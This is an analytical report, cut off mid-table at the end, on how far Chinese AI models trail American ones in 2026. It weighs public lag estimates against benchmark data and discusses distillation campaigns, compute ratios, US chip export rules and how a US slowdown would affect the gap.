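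Some commentators also benefit from the story that AI models are becoming a cheap commodity. The blogger thezvi wrote that many people, with various motives, "really, really want another DeepSeek moment to happen". Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist quoted by DW, said that Kimi K3 "commoditizes frontier models" and predicted that an American AI bubble could burst within three to 12 months. He put the difference in knowledge at 1 to 2%, too little for most customers to justify paying ten to twenty times as much. His argument is about price, and could be right even if Kimi K3 was five months behind.

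White House officials said that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by stealing the abilities of Anthropic's most powerful model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026). China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary of CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The US Commerce Department maintained that the United States was still ahead, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *China blows past America on AI* (2026). Despite its title, the piece says only that China was closing the gap.

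The Commerce Department was right that Kimi K3 was behind the frontier, since every combined index put it there. But CAISI, the department's testing centre, had published results for Kimi K3 only on hacking, where the model was unusually weak. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) presented these results as a challenge to the anxiety in Washington, four days after Shen had reported Fedasiuk's estimate that the lag was a matter of weeks. Neither the hacking score nor the front-end ranking was a good guide to Kimi K3's general ability.

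A more moderate figure was back in use by 13 August, when Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that Chinese models were "potentially only 3-6 months behind". He complained that CAISI no longer published results on how Chinese models manipulate content, so a short lag supported his demand for more testing.

### October to December 2026

The shortest estimate of the autumn appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (9 October 2026) quotes Zhang Yaqin, founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, about one generation of models. Zhang said it had been two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. The article doesn't date the remark. Two to three months would fit mid-July, when Kimi K3 was 84 days behind on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, but by October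 the same model was 169 days behind. Epoch's data don't support a lag of two to three years, or DW's five years, at any time since 2023.

China Daily also cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which found that the performance gap had fallen from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. These are gaps in test scores, and they depend on the tests used. Later that month, for example, the gap rose from 3 points to 12 in Artificial Analysis's new index.

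In the United States, Gul (2026) wrote on 28 November, in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, that commentators were debating whether to measure the gap in weeks or months. Gul thinks they may be watching for the wrong thing, because China has dozens of capable developers, and different ones could overtake American companies at different tasks without any Chinese model leading overall. ByteDance has arguably done this in video generation with Seedance. A lag based on the best Chinese model alone would not reflect this. Other American coverage that week was about the future, including the forecast of a lag of up to nine months that Ahmed (2026) discusses in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

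Congress was more concerned with keeping the lead than with how long it was. On 3 December Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about smuggled chips. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of endangering national security for years to raise Nvidia's profits (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who favours stricter controls, complained that Huang had not revealed how many chips reached China (*After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026).

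Nvidia, which has an interest in selling chips, could use either a short or a long lag to argue for more exports. A short lag suggests that export controls have failed, and a long one suggests that selling China more chips would do little harm. Supporters of controls can also use either, presenting a long lag as proof that controls work and a short one as proof that they are too weak.

### The figures against measurements of the same day

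The next table compares five statements from 2026 with the best Chinese model's lag on the day each was made, calculated from the dates in Epoch's and Artificial Analysis's data. For Zhang's statement, the table uses the day the article appeared.

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Stated lag | Epoch's index, strict rule | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Sacks | 6 to 9 months | 6.7 months | – |
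| 15 July | Chhabra | 6 to 9 months | 7.9 months | about 4.3 months |
| 18 July | Fedasiuk | "a matter of weeks" | 4.5 months | 2.8 months |
| 13 August | Khanna | 3 to 6 months | 5.3 months | 3.7 months |
| 9 October | Zhang | 2 to 3 months | at most 7.2 months | at most 5.6 months |

The figure for 15 July in the last column comes from the Intelligence Index and the others from the Progress Index. The October figures are upper limits because Zhipu's GLM-5.3, or another model from late summer, may have scored higher than Kimi K3.

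Sacks, Chhabra and Khanna have different interests, but all gave ranges that contain Epoch's figure. The ranges are wide. Three to six months and six to nine months together cover most of the lags measured for 2026, so a speaker who picks either range is unlikely to be far off. The speakers' interests show more clearly in the claims they add, such as Chhabra's estimate of 12 to 18 months without distillation, which can't be compared with any existing measurement.

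Timing probably distorts public statements about the lag more than dishonesty does. Journalists ask about the lag just after a strong Chinese model comes out, when it is shortest. Sacks's first estimate followed the release of R1, and Fedasiuk's followed that of Kimi K3. People then repeat such estimates for months while the lag grows, as may have happened with Zhang's.

Inside knowledge of one company's models is of limited use in estimating the lag, which also depends on its competitors' models. Chhabra, who presumably knew what Anthropic had not yet released, said on 15 July that the company had "a pretty good handle on the lead", but Moonshot was about to launch a model that cut the lag by more than three months on Epoch's index. Recorded Future compares American fears about Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had poor data on Soviet missiles until satellite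 images became available around 1961. The comparison fits unreleased models, which outsiders can't inspect, but anyone can test a model once it is on sale, so there is then little reason to prefer an executive's estimate to the test scores.

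## Evidence on what chips and distillation contribute

Chhabra claimed that the American lead would have been 12 to 18 months without distillation, but gave no calculation. The claim can be checked roughly, and the result depends mainly on how much computing power distillation saves and how much Chinese developers have to begin with. Nobody knows either number well. Under plausible values, Chinese developers without American models to learn from could be no further behind than they are now, or about three times as far behind.

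### How distillation works

In testimony to the US Senate, the policy researcher Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one AI model to generate outputs that can serve as training data for another. The two models are usually called the teacher and the student. In the original 2015 technique, the student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Customers of a closed model mostly see only the finished text, so Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls today's practice "synthetic data" instead.

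CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank that wants tougher measures against the practice, describes how a teacher can help at several stages of training. Put in order, they look like this:

1. The developer writes prompts that call for the skills it wants, such as fixing bugs in large programs.
2. The teacher answers them, ideally with its reasoning. Many American developers hide the reasoning for this very reason.
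3. The developer throws out wrong or sloppy answers, sometimes with the teacher's help.
4. The student trains to imitate the answers that are left.
5. The student practises on hard problems by trial and error (reinforcement learning), and the teacher can grade the attempts that a simple program can't.

Distillation can work on a small scale. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples.

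Most of the saving comes from skipping failed attempts. In trial-and-error training, a model learns little from a problem it never solves. If a student model solves a type of problem once in 100 attempts, and imitating a teacher model raises that to one in five, it needs about five attempts per success instead of 100. The teacher's answers are also generated on the American company's hardware, which leaves the Chinese developer's chips free for other work.

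Some abilities transfer much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) collects the scores of students that DeepSeek made by distilling its own R1 into smaller Qwen models:

| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier mathematics) | GPQA (science questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| Student with 32 billion parameters | 73% | 94% | 62% |
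| Student with 7 billion | 56% | 93% | 49% |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 29% | 84% | 34% |

The smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH but did little better than guessing on GPQA, where each question has four options. The table has no scores from before distillation, so it doesn't show how much the students gained from R1. Size is also less of a limit for a flagship such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

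More importantly for the lag, imitation doesn't replace trial and error. A developer that wants a model to work well in many different environments still has to build those environments and run the training. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay on the blog beren.io, goes further and denies that outputs from frontier models are the main driver of Chinese progress, though it calls them an excellent way to get a reasoning model started.

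Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer reach broad, near-frontier ability with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. The evidence is limited. The open model Olmo 3 beat others of its size after training on a sixth of the data, but distillation was only part of its training method. OpenAI's small models may have several times fewer parameters than the larger models they were distilled from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only 56% of the time, although the small model does considerably worse on some benchmarks.

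### How much distillation there is

The best numbers come from Anthropic, which can see the traffic but also campaigns for tighter controls. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and in June it added Alibaba. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, compiled the figures in October in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI put the first 16 million exchanges at 150 to 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. The last column applies the same rate to each company:

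| Company | Exchanges with Claude, at least | Tokens at Lambert's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | 270 to 720 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 120 to 325 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 32 to 85 billion |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.4 to 3.8 billion |

By comparison, Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate good answers with 6.4 billion tokens. CNAS argues that even a third of the February total would exceed this by orders of magnitude, but a third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or eight to 21 times as much. The three companies also didn't take equal shares. MiniMax's was far larger than the R1 dataset, but DeepSeek's was smaller.

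These counts cover only what Anthropic detected, and nobody outside the company has checked them. They also leave out campaigns against other providers. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at its models' reasoning, and OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs automatically and used intermediaries to get around its restrictions, according to Just Security.

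US security agencies draw a much stronger conclusion. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory that named six developers and called distillation "the critical core" of their work. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data but don't measure how much it helped them.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, more than six months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they give.

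The advisory also states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Kimi K3 launched 37 days after Fable 5, so if this is right, the data must have gone into the last weeks of training. Kimi K3 also scores lower on Epoch's index than GPT-5.4 Pro, which was on sale three months before Fable 5. Data from Fable 5 may have improved particular skills, but Moonshot had older teacher models available that were good enough to explain Kimi K3's general level.

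SCSP compares the distillation campaigns with Epoch's index. Reading from a chart, it puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at roughly 26 points in September 2023, three in January 2025 and nine in November 2025. It later puts Fable 5 five points above Kimi K3. At 14 points a year, the last three gaps convert to about three, eight and four months. SCSP warns that these figures don't show what caused the gap to narrow. The timing is another reason for caution, because most of the narrowing happened before late 2024, the earliest date the agencies give for the campaigns, and the gap then tripled while the campaigns were under way. It might have grown more without distillation.

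Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The documents show that distillation has spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. They also show that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though it doesn't tell companies to distil American models. Alibaba researchers, for example, used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and score training material in other languages for small Qwen models.

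This is good evidence that the practice is common, but weak evidence about the lag. In the examples, small models are trained on the output of old ones, which is not how anyone reaches the frontier. In a paper from February 2026, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o, which was then 21 months old, to teach a model to divide up programming work. A company that distilled the newest Claude for its flagship model would also have little reason to publish that. An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents dealt with military uses, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026).

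### Chinese replies

At meetings in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They told American officials they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no specific promises. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

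A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes the American campaign to unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models. However, CNAS reports that Wang Xiang, a researcher at the same university, has said Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". The Shanghai Jiao Tong team that distilled o1 also warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

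Some prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. Chinese developers publish those models for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors.

### Computing power on both sides

Estimates from late 2026 give the United States seven to nine times as much AI computing power as China. Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organisation Forethought. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) gave the United States 77% of capacity and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six. The sources use different counting methods, so the rise from six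 to nine may not be real.

National totals also don't show the large differences between companies. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI. Parrack, however, puts the ratio between one leading American lab and a Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to 1. Both figures can be right, because large technology groups such as Alibaba have far more money than MiniMax or Zhipu.

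Chinese developers use Nvidia chips bought legally, smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and Chinese-made chips. The rented chips make the national ratio particularly uncertain, because a count by location assigns a data centre in Malaysia or the United States to that country even if a Chinese lab uses it.

The most detailed account of the domestic chips, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, July 2025), found that Huawei made about 200,000 AI chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered roughly a million to China. Huawei was aiming for 400,000 in 2025. Its best chip was a third as fast as Nvidia's B200, so even 400,000 of them would have equalled about 134,000 B200s. Fewer than half the chips from Huawei's manufacturer worked, compared with 90% at Taiwan's TSMC, and developers complained of unstable software. Huawei's supply wasn't entirely domestic.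 TSMC is thought to have made more than two million of the main components for firms secretly buying for Huawei.

A developer with a tenth of the computing power isn't ten times as far behind, partly because the final training run of a flagship model uses only a fraction of a company's chips. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, another version of the RAND commentary, compares chips to production lines. A manufacturer with few lines can still build one excellent product, but it can't make as many units or test as many new designs. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* therefore considered the number of chips one Chinese lab can gather in one place more important than the national total. It judged that China had enough to match a cluster like xAI's in Memphis, with about 100,000 chips, but expected a single frontier model to need millions by 2030.

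Followers also spend less on finding out what works. After OpenAI showed that reasoning models were possible, DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that Epoch guesses OpenAI used for o1. But followers still have to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

### What the lag would be without them

These figures allow a simple calculation. Effective computing power is the amount a developer uses, multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Suppose it grows at the frontier by the same factor every year, and the follower always has the same fraction of it. The lag is then the time the frontier took to grow by the remaining disadvantage:

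*lag in years = log(computing disadvantage ÷ saving from distillation) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)*

If the follower has a tenth of the computing power and distillation reduces the computing power it needs by a factor of three, it is still behind by a factor of 3.3. With the frontier growing elevenfold a year, that gap amounts to a lag of six months. Without distillation, the gap would be the full factor of ten and the lag would be 11.5 months.

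The table assumes a lag of six months today and works out the yearly growth that each combination requires:

| Computing disadvantage | Saving from distillation | Yearly growth required | Lag without distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | none | 12 times | 6 months |
| 3.5 times | 2 times | 3 times | 13 months |
| 10 times | none | 100 times | 6 months |
| 10 times | 3 times | 11 times | 11.5 months |
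| 10 times | 5 times | 4 times | 20 months |

Chhabra's claim that distillation halved the lead is equivalent to a roughly threefold saving in computing power for a developer with a tenth as much of it. This is within Epoch's "several-fold", so it is reasonable for a company as small as Zhipu. But if the leading Chinese labs are only 3.5 times short of computing power, as Parrack estimates, a six-month lag doesn't require any help from distillation. The answer therefore depends as much on the labs' actual shortage of computing power, which outsiders can't observe well, as on the effect of distillation. Growth of a hundredfold a year is hard to believe, so a developer that really has ten times less computing power must be getting substantial help, though some of it could come from copied methods.

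The same formula gives a rough idea of what American chips contribute. At twelvefold growth, halving a developer's computing power eventually adds a little over three months to its lag. Blablová and Rahman put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 90% before the export controls, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that it had dropped to 50%. If American chips still provide half of Chinese computing power, losing all of them would add those three months. If they provide five-sixths, as 2024 deliveries suggest, losing them would add nearly nine. At fourfold growth, the lag would increase by six months in the first case and more than 15 in the second. The increase would be gradual, because chips already installed keep working.

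The calculation treats all computing power as equally useful, which probably understates the effect of losing American chips. In 2025, ByteDance and Tencent planned to use Huawei's chips to serve customers and keep their Nvidia chips for training.

### If American labs slowed down

How Chinese developers keep up now also matters to the debate over whether American labs can slow down for safety without losing their lead. In November the forum user Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that, given the size of the lag, a pause of about a month wouldn't risk the American lead. According to a reply under the post, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 points on Epoch's index, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded on 23 April, six months before Kimi's launch.

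On 1 December tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, objected to this way of reasoning. They argue that today's lag reflects both sides working at full speed, while the decision depends on how large the gap would be if American labs slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a part built on domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States. The derived part includes distillation, smuggled chips, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models in research. They focus on distillation because it may contribute a lot and is comparatively easy to stop.

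A worked example shows why the division matters. Suppose Chinese models are six months of normal progress behind and currently improve as fast as American ones. Suppose also that the derived part of their progress slows down in step with the American labs, while the home-grown part continues as before:

| Home-grown share of Chinese progress | Time to catch up if American labs stop | Time to catch up at half speed |
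|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 12 months | 24 months |
| 25% | 24 months | 48 months |
| 0% | never | never |

Abu Baker's one-month pause is safe in every row because it would shorten the six-month lag by at most one month. After a one-year pause, whether China overtakes the United States, draws level or stays behind depends on the home-grown share, and tilmanr and Schaeffer are right that the outcome can't be predicted from the current lag.

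The example is too optimistic in one respect. Chinese developers are still behind the best American models on sale and could keep distilling them during a pause, so the gap could go on closing for some time. The home-grown share would matter mainly once they had caught up with those models. Smuggled chips would also keep running. A slowdown would work as the table suggests only if American labs also blocked distillation or kept their best models to themselves.

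Parrack believes that the United States has room to slow down, even if its models lose part of their lead, because it would still have more computing power. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much computing power as another does research about 1.9 times as fast if both have equally good AI models to help. But Parrack warns that the lead is illusory if other countries can copy American models or steal their weights.

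As a rough guess at the home-grown share, the 1.9 figure implies that a Chinese lab working alone would progress at about 53% of the American speed. The lag has shown no clear trend since 2023, so Chinese models have improved about as fast as American ones, and the other 47% of their progress would have to come from outside. This split is close to the 50% row. However, it depends heavily on the assumed conversion from computing power to research speed, and the outside share would include published research and ideas that anyone can copy.

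### Telling home-grown from derived capability

The direct test would be to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the data nor the starting model, and that a single frontier training run costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments with small models are affordable and show that distillation can work very well on chosen benchmarks, but they can't show how much it adds to a flagship model that has already had months of other training.

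Comparing results across benchmarks doesn't settle the question either. Chinese models are closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles, as one would expect if their developers had copied the skills that are easiest to extract. But developers with few chips might also concentrate on the skills that customers pay for. CNAS thinks outsiders can't distinguish between the two explanations.

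Some researchers look for traces of distillation in the text models produce. If two models overuse the same unusual words and phrases, one may have trained on the other's outputs. Epoch AI describes one such analysis, which suggests that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Google's Gemini as a teacher. This method can identify a teacher but can't measure how much the student learned. It is also becoming less informative. Lambert notes in *How distillation is used today* that developers increasingly use open-weight models as teachers, and a model trained on Kimi's outputs might inherit some of Claude's habits even if its developer never used Claude.

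Chinese companies with more recorded Claude exchanges don't consistently have better models. MiniMax had nearly four times as many as Moonshot by February 2026, but Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 led the open-weight models that spring. DeepSeek had about 1% of MiniMax's number, and CAISI still rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested by May. If Claude's outputs were the main source of Chinese capability, the companies that collected the most should have the best models, so this counts against the agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development. The evidence isn't decisive, because DeepSeek may have relied on other American models or avoided detection, and companies differ in how well they use what they collect.

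The most informative evidence would come from successfully cutting off distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most and big technology companies, which have their own sources of data, much less. If the American security agencies are right, the lag of all six companies they named should keep growing for as long as the cut-off lasts. Researchers could compare Moonshot and Zhipu with ByteDance, which isn't on the agencies' list. But Washington tightened its chip controls and stepped up its campaign against distillation in the same autumn, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which caused it.

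## Reported delays and the November 2026 forecast of nine months

On 26 November 2026, a week after the tighter chip controls took effect, a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), described a delay at Zhipu and possibly longer gaps between major releases at Moonshot. The next day, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, a news analysis for Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind.

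The nine-month figure most likely comes from researchers at DeepSeek, who estimated in October what would happen if they could no longer distil American models. The figure has no date, and the estimate as reported leaves out the chip controls. A nine-month lag may also not be unusual. On Epoch's index, the best Chinese model of early December will be nine months behind in late January 2027 unless a better one comes out first.

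### The rule on data centres abroad

For years, a Chinese company that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in another country. The US government had held since 2009 that selling computing power over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In Johor, Malaysia, for example, a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

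The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. The bureau is the Commerce Department's export-control agency, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A seller needs a licence to ship advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

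"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network. It equals roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips, by the conversion in The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). That is low for a frontier model developer, since xAI's Memphis cluster already had about 100,000 chips by CSIS's count.

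A second requirement depends on the country. Any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, unless it goes to an American company and the seller reports it. These examples apply both requirements:

| Advanced chips go to | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A data centre in Japan that rents the equivalent of 1,000 H100s to a Chinese AI developer | yes |
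| The same centre, renting to the developer's Singapore subsidiary | yes, because of the parent company |
| The same centre, renting the equivalent of 500 H100s and nothing else to Chinese companies | no |
| The same centre, running a Chinese online shop's product recommendations | no, the rule exempts them |
| A Malaysian company's data centre without Chinese customers | yes, because of the country |
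| An American company's data centre in Malaysia without Chinese customers | no, if the seller reports the shipment |

The rule won't have its full effect for some time. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a business that needs new chips every year or two, but it doesn't stop the business from using the chips it has. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the limit or how it adds up linked data centres.

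Chinese developers still have some ways to get computing power. They can rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected data centres. This helps little with training one large model, where thousands of chips constantly exchange data, but it would be enough for serving customers and would free a company's own chips for training. According to its summary, the rule covers overseas data centres, so it seems not to restrict renting inside the United States. It also does not apply to chips already in China. Legal imports may continue too, because in January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved sales of Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review.

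Evasion is harder to predict. The licence requirement for data centres depends on what the seller knows about their customers, and front companies are set up to hide who those customers are. Under the rule, data centres and exporters must check indirect ownership, and countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

Within days, Moonshot cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips at an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia halted server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, The News International reported. Data centres in Asia began looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. At the lower price, Moonshot's $150 million would have rented about 2,400 B300s for a year, a significant number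 for a company of its size.

### Blocking distillation

The US government has mostly left the fight against distillation to the companies. By mid-October it had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*).

Anthropic said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges. The company added a feature called "preserved thinking" that restricts how customers can edit the earlier conversation, which software normally sends back to the model with each new request. Such edits can help extract the model's reasoning, the most valuable part for training another model. According to Zhou, Anthropic also strengthened the isolation between its older and newer models.

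How well the blocking works is uncertain. On 29 October, Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had both benefited from distilling one of OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI had evidently not stopped distillation by early autumn, though tilmanr and Schaeffer regard it as comparatively easy to stop. The DeepSeek model came out on 17 October and the Kimi model on 23 October, so they provide little evidence about defences that took effect later that month, and none about Anthropic's.

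### Zhipu's late model and Moonshot's warning

Reuters' report of 26 November relies on unnamed people "familiar with the matter". Two of them said that Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November and had not done so. That alone would mean little, since the month had four days left. But one of the two also said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible for the delay. Zhipu had hoped to finish and release the model by the end of the year, this person said, but the chip rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

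That would be a delay of two to four months, or more, from the original plan. The evidence for its cause is thin, since only one anonymous source blames the safeguards, and only in part. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as Zhipu's current models, and a training run of that size can go wrong for reasons unrelated to American policy. Zhipu did not immediately respond to the request for comment.

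On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Zhipu says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The rule may not cut off all of that power, because it still allows low-volume rentals and licences.

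The six months between major releases must leave out some intermediate versions, because Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in October, about three months apart. K3.1 Pro was numbered as a minor update but cut the lag as much as a new generation would have. If Moonshot can keep improving its existing models while it waits for the computing power to train a new one, the lag will grow less than one would expect from the interval between major releases. Zhipu also improved an existing model, with GLM-5.4.

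### The origin of the nine months

Ahmed's headline blames the possible nine-month lag on export controls, "maturing chip stacks" and the crackdown on distillation. It gives no starting lag and no date. (The second item is an odd one in a list of threats, since more mature Chinese chips ought to help Chinese developers.)

The same figure had appeared a day earlier with more detail. According to The News International, which repeats much of the Reuters report, DeepSeek's researchers estimated internally in October that their lag behind the best American models could grow to nine months, from roughly three to six, if distillation were completely cut off. Ahmed files the article under DeepSeek and Huawei, so the headline's number probably comes from this estimate, though it may have another source.

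If it is the same estimate, the headline is broader than the estimate was. DeepSeek's researchers were writing only about their own company and distillation, a month before the chip rule appeared. They assumed a complete cut-off, which had not happened that month if Reuters was right about the two models trained on GPT-6 Astra. "Up to nine months" also sounds like an upper limit, but the researchers gave nine months as the result of losing distillation alone. Adding the chip rule could make the lag longer.

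The estimate is still worth taking seriously, although nobody outside DeepSeek has seen the calculation. DeepSeek knows what it distils, and an internal figure is less likely to be propaganda than a public one. Nine months is twice the midpoint of the starting range, and Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra also implied that distillation had halved the lag. People on opposite sides of the dispute therefore agree on the proportion, if not on the number of months.

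DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had already given a longer estimate in July. He said China's AI industry trailed America's by six to 18 months, mainly because it lacked computing power, not talent (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). If he is right, a nine-month lag would not be new, and the chip rule should worry Chinese developers more than the loss of distillation. But he was describing a whole industry, whose lag is harder to measure than a single model's.

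A nine-month lag would also be ordinary by historical standards. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a maximum of 14.

### A simple model of release intervals

None of these reports says whether the nine months are a peak, an average or a lag at release. A simple model, which does not come from any of them, shows how much this matters. Suppose the frontier advances steadily, and each new Chinese model is three months behind on the day it comes out. Between releases the lag grows by a month every month, so:

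*peak lag = lag at release + interval between releases*

*average lag = lag at release + half the interval*

| Interval between releases | Lag at release | Average lag | Peak lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4.5 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 12 months | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months |

With a release every three months, the lag moves between three and six months, the range DeepSeek's researchers start from. If the interval between releases grows to six months, the lag peaks at nine. If it grows to 12, the lag averages nine months and peaks at 15. The nine-month forecast could therefore describe a mild slowdown or a severe one, depending on whether it refers to the peak or the average.

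Three months is a reasonable estimate of the lag at release on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, where Raschka put Kimi K3 95 days behind and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind. On Epoch's index, both models were further behind at release, and every figure in the table would be one to three months higher.

The model generously assumes that a developer who takes twice as long between releases also makes twice as much progress. If Moonshot released a model every 12 months but each one improved only as much as it now does in six, the lag would never return to three months. It would climb to 15 months, drop to nine at the next release, then climb to 21 and drop to 15. Moonshot's warning could mean either that the company would release less often but develop as fast as before, or that it would develop at half speed. The second is what one would expect from a company that has lost half its computing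 power.

The model errs in the other direction by including only one developer. The national lag falls whenever any Chinese company beats the previous best Chinese model. If two companies each released a model every 12 months, six months apart, and each new model was the best Chinese one so far, the lag would still peak at nine months. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek all released strong models in 2026, so a delay at one of them might not increase the lag. The new measures, however, affect all of these companies at once.

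### Domestic chips, stockpiles and efficiency

Moonshot's warning allows a guess at how much it depends on foreign data centres. If the time between releases is inversely proportional to computing power, a doubling of the interval means that half of Moonshot's computing power is abroad. The next table starts from that assumption and keeps the lag at release at three months:

| After losing all overseas computing power | Interval | Average lag | Peak lag |
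|---|---|---|---|
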